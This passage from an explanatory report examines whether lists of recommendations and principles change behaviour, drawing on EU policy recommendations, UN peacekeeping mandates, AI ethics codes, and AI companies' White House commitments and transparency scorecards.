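The European Union's recommendations are closer to a voluntary list. Each year the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes economic reforms for each member country, and national ministers adopt the recommendations, sometimes with changes. The Commission later rates each country's progress. EU law allows fines in some cases, but by 2019 the EU had never opened the procedure for countries with "excessive" economic imbalances. Countries carried out recommendations backed by this threat no better than the others.

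Wolff and Efstathiou (2019), in *What drives implementation of the European Union's policy recommendations*, collected the Commission's ratings from 2013 to 2018. A single recommendation can contain several requests. One that Spain received in 2017 covered both research spending and a law on its internal market. Wolff and Efstathiou therefore divided the recommendations into 1,901 parts. A country received between 1 and 46 parts a year, and about 13 on average.

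They found that countries with fewer parts made more progress on each one, after accounting for deficits, the quality of government, the policy area and other factors. The difference is modest, as their rounded estimate implies that ten more parts reduce the odds of a better rating by about 18%. Overall, countries made at least "some progress" on 48% of parts. At that rate, a country with 13 parts would make some progress on about six. With 23 parts, the rate would fall to about 43%, but the number would rise to nearly ten. Even if length caused the whole difference, the longer list would produce more reform in total, unless the extra items were trivial or the country would have done them anyway.

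### Fewer recommendations, worse results

The Commission issued fewer and shorter recommendations under Jean-Claude Juncker, who became its president in late 2014. Efstathiou and Wolff (2018), in *Is the European Semester effective and useful?*, noticed that implementation began to decline at the same time. The decline remained when they allowed for changes in which countries and subjects the recommendations covered.

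The table uses the later dataset. Scores run from 0 for no progress to 100 for full implementation, and we calculated the averages.

| Year of recommendations | No or limited progress | Some progress | Substantial progress or full implementation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 51% | 37% | 12% | 37.5 |
| 2014 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 37.5 |
| 2015 | 52% | 40% | 7% | 35.7 |
| 2016 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 34.8 |
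| 2017 | 54% | 43% | 3% | 35.2 |
| 2018 | 62% | 34% | 4% | 32.4 |

Shorter lists can go with better implementation even though implementation fell when the lists got shorter, because the first pattern comes mostly from differences between countries. Governments with shorter lists generally did better. But when Wolff and Efstathiou compared each country only with itself in other years, the link disappeared, meaning that a government did not clearly do better in the years when its own list was shorter. This test is demanding, and nearly all of the study's other findings disappeared as well, so it doesn't prove that length has no effect.

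In a hypothetical example, one country starts with a list of 10 parts and scores 45, and another starts with 20 parts and scores 35. The Commission then cuts their lists to 6 and 12 parts. In the same year, pressure for reform eases, and both scores fall by five points, to 40 and 30. The country with the shorter list scores higher in both years, yet both countries score lower after the cut.

Countries with long lists may comply less because they have more serious problems or weaker administrations, rather than because the lists are long. Statistical controls only partly capture these differences. Poor compliance can also lengthen the list. Darvas (2024), in *Countries are still slow to follow European Union policy recommendations*, notes that the Commission dropped recommendations that countries had implemented but repeated several that they hadn't.

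There are also good explanations for the decline after 2014. Spain, Italy and Slovenia had recently come close to losing the ability to borrow from investors, which gave them a strong reason to reform. That pressure eased as the euro crisis faded. Wolff and Efstathiou found that countries did more when their budget deficits were larger and when one measure of default risk was higher, although another measure of risk showed no such link. Governments may also have done the easiest reforms first and left harder ones for later. Shorter lists might have slowed the decline, but the Commission changed its approach for everyone at once, so there are no countries with unchanged lists for comparison.

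Some scores are low because governments act slowly and the Commission usually publishes its ratings only about eight months after the recommendations are adopted. When it reassessed all the recommendations since 2011, the average score as of mid-2017 was 49. Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, among others, looked much better over the longer period, while Britain, Finland and Poland showed no further progress.

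### Hard reforms stay hard on a short list

The subject of the Commission's recommendations mattered much more for compliance than their number. From 2013 to 2018, recommendations on financial services had an average score of 53, while those on broadening the tax base averaged 22. In Wolff and Efstathiou's basic model, being about financial services helps a recommendation as much as removing roughly 80 other parts from the list, which is more than any country received.

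The EU's 2021 recommendations make it easier to separate difficulty from length, because 26 countries each received exactly four, all about public finances. Darvas reports the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the EU recommended in 2021 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Support the recovery, keep up public investment and limit the growth of other spending | 0.83 |
| Return to prudent budgets "when economic conditions allow" | 0.67 |
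| Increase investment to raise growth | 0.59 |
| Make structural reforms that help fund public priorities and keep public finances sustainable | 0.39 |

In a single year, the same governments scored more than twice as high on the easiest item on their short list as on the hardest. The easiest was to keep supporting their economies during the pandemic. Most were already doing so, and the EU had suspended its budget rules, so the high score shows compliance but very little steering. A short list can therefore look effective because it requires less of governments.

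This also distorts comparisons over time. The average score for fiscal recommendations rose from 0.28 in 2017–2018 to 0.59 in 2022–2023, but the later recommendations included easier tasks, such as investing with the help of EU money. Recommendations on the long-term sustainability of public finances and pensions scored only 0.34.

Tying money to the recommendations did not help much either. To receive grants and loans from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, governments had to submit plans that addressed all or a significant share of their recommendations from 2019 and 2020. The Commission gave every plan the top mark on this requirement. Darvas nevertheless finds that implementation increased little, and mostly for the easier fiscal recommendations. One possible reason is that the plans covered the recommendations less fully than the Commission thought.

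Tax is a hard subject, and governments have been slow to act on EU recommendations about it. Dom, Greppi-Maturana and Saint-Amans (2025), in *Shifting priorities, slow progress*, examined the tax recommendations that the EU issued from 2011 to 2024. By 2025, governments had substantially or fully implemented only about 14% of them, compared with about 19% of recommendations on other subjects. The results for recommendations from 2011 and from 2019 were broadly similar, so lack of time doesn't explain the low rate. Countries differed widely, with France having implemented 42% of its tax recommendations and Germany 3%.

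Dom and colleagues worry that the EU is overloading tax policy with too many objectives, though they don't test whether this reduces compliance. Their data do show that the Commission's recommendations moved away from older priorities. About 65% of its tax recommendations in 2011 concerned taxes on labor. By 2020 almost none did, and new priorities such as tax avoidance had replaced them, even though governments had mostly not carried out the earlier advice. Adding priorities could therefore weaken the influence of those already on a list even if governments can handle many tasks, because the people pressing them to act also have limited attention. Vague wording is another possible cause of the poor results. When a government is told to "broaden the tax base", it's hard to tell which taxes it should change or whether it has complied.

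### When the tasks have little in common

UN peacekeeping missions offer a different kind of test, because researchers can compare how many tasks a mission has with how varied they are. Blair, Di Salvatore and Smidt, in *When Do UN Peacekeeping Operations Implement Their Mandates?*, studied 12 missions in Africa. They divided the tasks into security, such as protecting civilians; peacebuilding, such as organizing elections; and issues that affect all of a mission's work, such as human rights. They then measured how evenly each mandate spread its tasks across the three groups, using the formula

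F = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

where each s is one group's share of the tasks. In 2015 the mission in South Sudan had 10 tasks, half in security and half in peacebuilding, so F was 0.5. The mission in Liberia had more tasks, 17, but 13 of them were in peacebuilding, which puts F below 0.4. By this measure, the shorter mandate was the more fragmented one.

Missions with more fragmented mandates carried out a smaller share of their peacebuilding tasks, even after the researchers accounted for the number of tasks. The link was weaker for security tasks. Blair and colleagues argue that varied mandates force soldiers, police and civilian staff, who have different habits and aims, to work together and compete for resources. Election experts and legal reformers may find it easier to cooperate with each other than with troops. This fits the simulations in which organizations with several unrelated goals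 struggled to find changes that helped all of those goals.

Missions in fragile countries might both receive varied mandates and struggle for other reasons. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each mandate's fragmentation from the average across all current missions, since the Security Council tends to follow trends when it writes mandates. They describe this method as imperfect. They also measured only whether a mission worked on a task, according to the Secretary-General's reports, so a mission would get the same credit for organizing a disastrous election as for organizing a good one.

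## Do lists of AI ethics principles change what developers do?

There is little evidence that lists of AI ethics principles change what developers do. The IMF and the European Commission review how governments respond to their lists, but most AI principles have no such reviewer. An experiment with a professional code found no effect on software developers' decisions. When companies report on how they follow an international code, they give the most detail about work such as testing and security, which they have other reasons to do. The principles have influenced later guidelines and reporting rules, which may matter more. None of this research tests whether longer lists work worse than shorter ones.

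### More documents, similar words

New sets of AI principles were "coming in waves" by early 2018, Jessica Fjeld of Harvard recalls in an interview with the Berkman Klein Center (2020). Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the principles and guidelines then available and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Companies and government agencies had each written slightly more than a fifth. The researchers sorted the contents into 11 values, none of which appeared in every document, but the documents were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy.

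Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 prominent documents and found eight themes, which they divided into 47 principles. Many of the documents covered all eight, according to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic. A later review by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, cited in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers 200 guidelines. A wider search may explain part of the increase from 84 to 200.

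The number of items in these reviews depends on how finely the reviewers divide the principles, so it doesn't show how many things a developer has to do. Reviewers can count eight items or 47 in the same 36 documents, much as the list of development goals looks longer when we count targets instead of goals.

Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents differed on what the five common principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. For example, one company might take transparency to mean telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot, while another might take it to mean publishing the sources of its training data. In *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 companies that had reported on a later international code, and noticed that companies still used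 "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses.

### Shopping for principles

A single list of principles can get longer, as the development goals did, or the number of lists can grow. AI ethics has mainly gained more lists, since the OECD's has only five principles for AI systems but competes with dozens of others.

In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019) argues that this abundance of principles allows "ethics shopping", which he defines as choosing or mixing principles from those on offer to justify existing behavior, instead of changing the behavior to meet a public standard. A company that does this complies with its principles, but they don't change what it does. Floridi adds that when some organizations publish principles, others publish their own for fear of looking left behind. This makes it hard for outsiders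 to tell whether two companies are following the same standard.

A toy example shows why adding more documents and adding more principles to each document can have opposite effects. Suppose a company's current practices have an even chance of satisfying any given principle, independently of the others. They then have a 1 in 32 chance of satisfying every principle in a five-principle document. If the company can choose among 84 such documents, there is a 93% chance that at least one requires no change. If each document has ten principles, the chance falls to 8%. Longer documents therefore make it harder for a company to find one it already satisfies, provided it has to accept the document whole. If it can mix principles from several documents or write its own, longer documents don't constrain it, because every extra principle gives it more to choose from.

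Real documents overlap, so 84 of them offer less choice than the example assumes. Floridi concedes that many of their differences are only in wording, though he thinks loose wording still lets companies interpret principles to suit themselves. He describes ethics shopping as a risk but does not document a company doing it. Ethics shopping is plausible, since American members of the UN Global Compact improved mainly where improvement cost little.

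Floridi's remedy is a single public standard. He recommends the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, and discloses that he belonged to the group that wrote them. A single standard would make it harder for companies to choose whichever document suits them, but if its principles were vague, each company could still interpret them in its own favor.

### An experiment with a professional code

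A company that chooses its principles honestly still has to get its developers to act on them. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether reading a code of ethics helps in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body that had just revised it for the first time since 1992.

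The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". In one scenario, a developer could download data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

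The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an emissions test. Based on the published counts, 43% of the professionals who saw the code were willing to write such software, compared with 38% of those who had not seen it.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the control group, but even this gap was not statistically significant. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the study compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants said what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work, where they have deadlines and managers.

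Other experiments have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues modeled their experiment on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. But they cite several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, so we can't conclude that codes never work.

Knowing about a real case may influence decisions more than a code of ethics does. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal was willing to write the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. However, students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

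The experiment also can't show whether the length of the code matters, because everyone in the code group saw the same code. To test this, researchers could randomly assign developers either a short or a long list of principles, with equally precise wording and the same consequences. The reviews of guidelines and the studies of company reports don't isolate the effect of the number of principles either.

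### Medicine has a short list and much else

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives a reason to think that length is not the main problem. The AI principles have come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for patients' choices, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Their success in medicine makes a similar list for AI look promising. Mittelstadt argues that the principles work in medicine because of four other things, which AI development lacks:

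- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their employers may want things that users don't.
- Medicine has a long professional history, which has produced norms of good conduct.
- Medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice.
- Legal and professional bodies can hold doctors to account.

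If Mittelstadt is right, cutting a list of AI principles to four would accomplish little. The lack of a shared aim also helps explain why the principles are vague. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, principles become more abstract as drafters try to accommodate every viewpoint. Bargaining over the development goals had a similar result, although that list also became long.

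Mittelstadt argues from a comparison of two professions but doesn't measure how much each of the four differences between them matters. Some of these differences can also shrink. The European Union's AI Act, for example, now provides some of the legal accountability that was missing in 2019.

### From five principles to 39 questions

Defenders of principles can reply that a list may still affect developers indirectly, by shaping later laws and standards. The OECD principles are a good test of this because their influence is easy to trace.

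In 2023 the G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The principles build on the OECD's, according to a Canadian government guide, ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*. The code turns the principles into 11 actions, such as testing for risks and marking AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on which companies could report what they do about these actions. It has 39 questions, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

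The principles also led to the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a guide on checking for and reducing harm that two OECD committees approved in January 2026 (OECD, 2026). An earlier OECD announcement (2025) describes it as practical help for companies implementing the principles. The OECD's revised questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, lists the guidance among the standards that companies can say they use.

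The OECD principles influenced later documents, and the list grew at each step, from five principles to 11 actions and then 39 questions. One question in the revised version offers 17 practices to tick. Much of this growth makes existing items more specific. It is easier to tell whether a company uses outside red-teamers than whether its AI is "robust", so a list that grows this way could steer behavior more.

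But every step in this chain is voluntary, and binding law may explain more of what companies do. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, points to companies' emphasis on EU legislation in their first Hiroshima reports. Ségerie and Salter (2026), in *Bridging frameworks*, describe a comparison in which 80% of the revised questions concerned requirements that EU rules also cover, and 58% of those (about 46% of all the questions) matched the EU rules strongly or partially. A company can reuse evidence it prepared for the EU in its Hiroshima report, and the report would then be weak evidence of the OECD principles' influence.

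Principles may also have influenced the laws. Ienca and Vayena (2020), who had helped count the 84 documents, mapped such guidelines for a Council of Europe committee, and the Council later adopted a treaty on AI. Officials therefore had the principles available when they considered new rules, but the rules might have been just as strong without them.

### What companies report in detail

The Hiroshima reports are some of the best available evidence on what companies do with a list of principles. By late November 2025, 24 organizations had submitted reports, including AI developers, telephone companies and small consulting firms. The shortest report was nine pages. Bogen and colleagues list 10 pages from Anthropic, 28 from Google, 30 from OpenAI and 60 from Microsoft. Length is a poor measure of substance, though, because some companies linked to other documents instead of answering.

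The table combines their findings with *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the first 20 reports.

| Subject | What companies often describe | What they describe less |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and testing for risks | Red-teaming and AI-assisted testing | Error rates and benchmark results |
| Managing risks and security | Secure test environments, simulated break-ins, live monitoring | How they carry out measures against specific risks |
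| Privacy | The existence of privacy policies, encryption | How they hide personal details in training data |
| Governance | Committees, board oversight, incident plans | Who is responsible, and how the company ensures it |
| Marking AI content | Telling users that AI is involved | Watermarks and similar tools, which larger firms are piloting |
| Working with outsiders | Partnerships with universities and governments | Work with civil society groups |

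Companies tended to describe what they were already good at. Small developers gave detailed answers about testing but not about governance. Telephone and IT companies described their ethics committees and legal reviews thoroughly but said less about risks specific to advanced AI. Companies may be adopting the easier measures, since a disclosure notice is easier to add than a working watermark. The gaps may also be reasonable, because a company that doesn't train models has little to report about training them.

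Some of the vagueness comes from the questionnaire, since many questions covered whether a company did something but not how. Most companies also didn't separate what they had done from what they planned or were trying out, so a reader can't always tell whether they comply.

The OECD doesn't grade the reports, whereas Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House promises. Some participants objected strongly when Ema and colleagues showed them a sample ranking. The OECD argues in its summary that ranking could penalize honesty and discourage companies from taking part. That is a real risk for a voluntary program, but without any comparison, a company gains little by doing more than its competitors.

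Participation was selective too. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations that helped design the framework submitted a report. Meta and Mistral AI, for example, helped design it but are not among the 24.

Several participants said that reporting clarified roles within their companies and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is modest evidence that reporting steers behavior, though it concerns coordination more than product safety and comes from people who had chosen to take part. Other companies mostly reorganized information they had already published. Some interviewees wanted a word or page limit because long reports are hard to read, which suggests that more detail can have a drawback even when it makes a company's conduct easier to check.

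UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation analyzed disclosures and survey answers covering 2,972 companies and found that AI governance and impact assessment remain uneven, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. We can't tell from current practices which ones companies adopted because of a list of principles.

The revised questionnaire, launched in May 2026, combines tick boxes with written explanations, which makes companies easier to compare. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) reports that 31 organizations responded between June and September. Of these, 26 build or use AI agents, which are systems that can take actions on their own. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 20 of the 26 had specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole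 system, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach. A company can report that it has specific practices by ticking a box, while assessing the whole system takes a fuller explanation and probably more work.

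## Which of their White House commitments did AI companies keep?

By the end of 2024, public evidence showed that AI companies had kept about half of what they promised the White House. Nearly all of them described their products and joined a body for sharing information, but far fewer published the results of safety tests or told the government about risks. The companies seem to have adopted the commitments selectively, though some low scores reflect secrecy, strict scoring or promises that didn't suit the company. All the companies signed the same eight commitments, so the length of the list can't explain why they kept some and not others.

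### How the researchers scored the promises

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items, two to seven for each commitment, with wording taken from the White House text. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights into three items: storing the weights securely, running a program to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. A company earned a point for an item if documents it had published by December 31, 2024, showed that it had met that item. Wang and colleagues did not accept leaks or news reports as evidence.

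Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded points to a random half of the pairs would agree on about 50%. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, including the one-item gap between OpenAI in first place (83%) and Anthropic in second (80%).

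The companies' average score was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it signed in July 2024 and had only about five months to show results, while every other company had more than 15.

| Commitment | Average score | Item met most often (companies out of 16) | Item met least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 35% | Using outside testers (8) | Covering every risk on the White House's list (2) |
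| Share information about risks | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Secure storage (4 or 5) | Detecting insider threats (1 or 2) |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing program (7) | Starting a new program (4) |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Marking images, among others (15) | Marking audio (14) |
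| Report publicly on models | 64% | Capabilities (16) | Safety evaluations; results of adversarial tests (5 each) |
| Study and reduce societal risks | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% | Research on problems such as climate or cancer (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |

The overall average gives each item equal weight, so public reporting, with seven items, counts more than rewards for reporting flaws, with two. If each commitment counts equally instead, the average is 49%.

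### Why model weights have two scores

The average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results. The abstract of the version published in October 2025 still has 17%.

The item scores show that the gap comes from Palantir, which to the researchers' knowledge does not develop frontier models. They gave it all three points by default because the commitment did not apply. With those points, the 16 companies earned 11 of a possible 48, or 22.9%. Counting Palantir as zero gives 8 of 48, or 16.7%. The paper also states that 11 companies scored zero on this commitment, which is true only if Palantir is one of them. Leaving Palantir out makes more sense and gives 8 of 45, or about 18%.

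The overall average has a similar but smaller problem. Wang and colleagues' published abstract gives 52%, not 53%. The item scores average 53.3%, while the company totals in the text average 52.5% because those totals include fewer points for Palantir and one fewer for Scale AI. These differences don't affect the paper's conclusions.

### Did companies keep the convenient promises?

The commitment on public reporting provides the best test, because a company that kept the information secret broke its promise to publish it. Its seven items also include some that are much easier than others. A company that sells a model will want to describe what it can do, but testing it for dangers costs money and may produce embarrassing results.

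The table separates the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, from the other ten. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| What the company published | Forum members (of 6) | Other signatories (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 6 | 10 |
| Inappropriate uses | 6 | 9 |
| Limitations | 5 | 7 |
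| Appropriate uses | 5 | 7 |
| Effects on societal risks, such as bias | 4 | 3 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 | 0 |
| Results of adversarial tests | 3 | 2 |

On average, companies met 86% of the four items that describe the product and 35% of the three that concern its risks. The gap was much wider among companies outside the forum (83% against 17%) than among its members (92% against 67%). This may be because members tested their models for dangers anyway, so publishing some of the results took little extra work.

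Strict scoring accounts for some of the difference. To earn the point for safety evaluations, a company had to test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Cohere tested for toxicity and bias, and IBM and Nvidia also published safety evaluations. None of the three covered severe risks, so they all scored zero on this item.

The commitment to share information shows the same pattern. All 16 companies joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government body for developing standards. Nine shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that exchanged sensitive information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5%) met the researchers' requirement for sustained sharing with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. The counts of nine and seven may be too high, because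 Wang and colleagues gave most of those points for membership in a group rather than for evidence that a company had shared anything.

But companies also missed some easy items. OpenAI, the top scorer, got no points for describing its model's limitations or appropriate uses, though twelve companies earned points for each. No company met the item on helping citizens understand AI, which would cost far less than securing model weights. The scoring was strict here too. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the researchers gave no credit because it focused on what AI can do and not on its nature, limitations and effects.

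### Secrecy, poor fit and vague wording

Secrecy could explain much of the low score on model weights, because describing a security system in detail can help attackers. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company disclosed each of the three practices, so the others could probably say more without harm. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that companies that disclosed less have poor security.

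Companies can't easily cite secrecy as a reason for not rewarding people who report flaws, because outsiders need to know that a reward exists. But the scores understate how well companies kept this commitment. The White House text lets a company either start a new program or add AI to an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored these as two items, so a company needed both for full marks. Eight of the 16 companies had done at least one, so half, rather than 34%, had kept the commitment as written.

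The high score on marking AI-generated content is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Without the default points for content marking and for Palantir's weights, the overall average falls from 53% to about 50%.

Marking content takes real engineering work, so the effort a promise required doesn't by itself predict whether companies kept it. Six of the eight companies that make such models help lead a coalition developing a common technical standard for labeling content, which probably made the task easier. The commitment also left out what may be the hardest part. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it covers audio and images but apparently not text, which is difficult to watermark.

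Some commitments required less of some companies than of others. The commitment on weights covers those that are "proprietary and unreleased", so it requires less of Meta and Stability AI, which release the weights of some of their models. The commitments also applied only to future models. In July 2023 this meant models more powerful than any then released, so a small company that never reached the frontier would have had little to do. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not the commitments covered it.

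Vague wording made some promises easier to keep, but a vague promise can score high or low depending on how the scorer reads it. Under the commitment to work "generally" on societal risks, 12 companies earned the point for safety research, 11 for protecting children and 10 for privacy. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the child protection point for partnering with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The promise to empower trust and safety teams was just as vague, but the researchers looked for evidence that the team had enough resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection provided it.

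Assessments of the same commitment can conflict. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, said that OpenAI's reward program excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment, citing a 2023 OpenAI page and stating that the program covered model issues. Stein-Perlman also said that the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied but left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

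A yes-or-no score also can't show how well a company did something. OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming. But Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that the company rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

### Why a short list still produced uneven results

All 16 companies faced the same eight commitments, few enough for any of them to keep track of. Yet the number of companies that met a given commitment ranged from none to all 16. The commitments differed in cost, in how well they fitted the companies' existing business and in how easily outsiders could check them.

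The list was also longer than it looked, since its eight commitments contained 30 tasks. But companies showed no sign of doing worse on commitments with more tasks. Average scores ranged from 23% to 35% on the four commitments with two or three tasks, and from 53% to 92% on the four with four to seven. This is weak evidence, because the researchers decided how to divide the commitments into tasks, and the longer commitments happened to include several easy ones.

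The commitments were also not tied to one another, and no official body checked whether companies kept them all, so a company could announce that it had signed and then work on whichever ones it liked. Wang and colleagues recommend Anthropic's web page, which lists its commitments and what it did about each, as a model for other companies. But a company can overstate what it has done. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing documents about its models, though the researchers counted only what companies shared beyond public documents.

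The White House list may also have been short because the companies left out what they disagreed about. Ee and O'Brien note that the list has no rules for when a company may release a model's weights to the public, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the other companies. It also doesn't specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, so a company could find serious dangers, release the model anyway and still keep its promise to test.

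### Would the companies have done it anyway?

The scores measure compliance, and some of the scored conduct clearly wasn't a response to the White House. Salesforce earned its point on protecting children for its role in a task force, citing a 2019 source, and Scale AI earned a point for listing inappropriate uses in a 2022 policy, but both companies signed in September 2023. The researchers' search instructions also covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed.

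The timing is harder to interpret in other cases. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement. They must have planned it earlier, perhaps because they were already negotiating the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Amazon joined the leadership of the content-labeling coalition the same year. The commitments may have encouraged these steps, but so may new laws, customers or worries about reputation.

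The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. But six of the first seven make up the Frontier Model Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. So signing early probably mattered less than being a large developer of advanced models. Those developers could afford safety teams and already faced public pressure.

The study by Wang and colleagues can't show how much of the 53% came from the promises, because they did not score the same 30 items as of June 2023, before anyone had signed, or score similar companies that never signed.

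### A hundred items and a scorer who asked

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a list can change what AI companies do. It is the third edition of a 100-item scorecard that gives companies points for disclosing how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The index is not fully independent of the White House study, because the two use similar methods and share two researchers.

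The average score on the same 100 items rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The first edition relied on what companies had already published. For the second, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so they probably would not have published much of this information without it. Some of the new disclosures were easy to make, such as statements that a company had not used human labor to create its training data.

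The average score fell to 41 in 2025, though it is not directly comparable with the earlier average because the researchers had replaced many of the items and added Chinese companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies again disclosed much more about some subjects than others. They published many evaluations of their models, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the models' effects on the economy. IBM, an average performer on the White House commitments, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid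 a bad ranking but have little reason to aim for a very good one.

The type of customer a company serves may explain some of these differences. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that do so earned around five times as many points as the others for transparency about the resources used to build models, such as data and computing power. The scores also partly reflect how much work a company put into the index. Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, while the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic.

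### The newest grades

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, publishes grades only for whole areas, so we can't use them to track individual White House commitments.

The table compares the three scorecards for the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, plus Amazon and IBM, which appear in the other two scorecards.

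| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Transparency index, 2025 (change since 2024) | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle group (−14) | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group (−5) | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Middle group (−6) | C |
| Meta | 67% | Middle group (−29) | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | Middle group (−2) | Not graded |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Middle group (new) | D− |
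| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Middle group (new) | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 (new) | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Bottom group (−37) | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not scored | D− |

The four signatories in the AI Safety Index received better grades than all five non-signatories. The commitments may have helped, but the companies also differ in many other ways, including country, size and legal obligations. In the transparency index, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which hadn't signed, were in the same group as Anthropic and Google. The AI Safety Index also covers more than safety practices, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

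A few of the Future of Life Institute's comments concern the same subjects as the White House commitments. It praises Google DeepMind's watermarking and OpenAI's use of outside testers. Meta's rewards for reporting flaws now cover catastrophic risks, apparently an improvement on the program Stein-Perlman criticized in 2024. Three years after the first companies promised to secure their model weights, outsiders still can't tell whether they have. Companies rarely disclose enough, so the institute did not assess how well they protect their weights.

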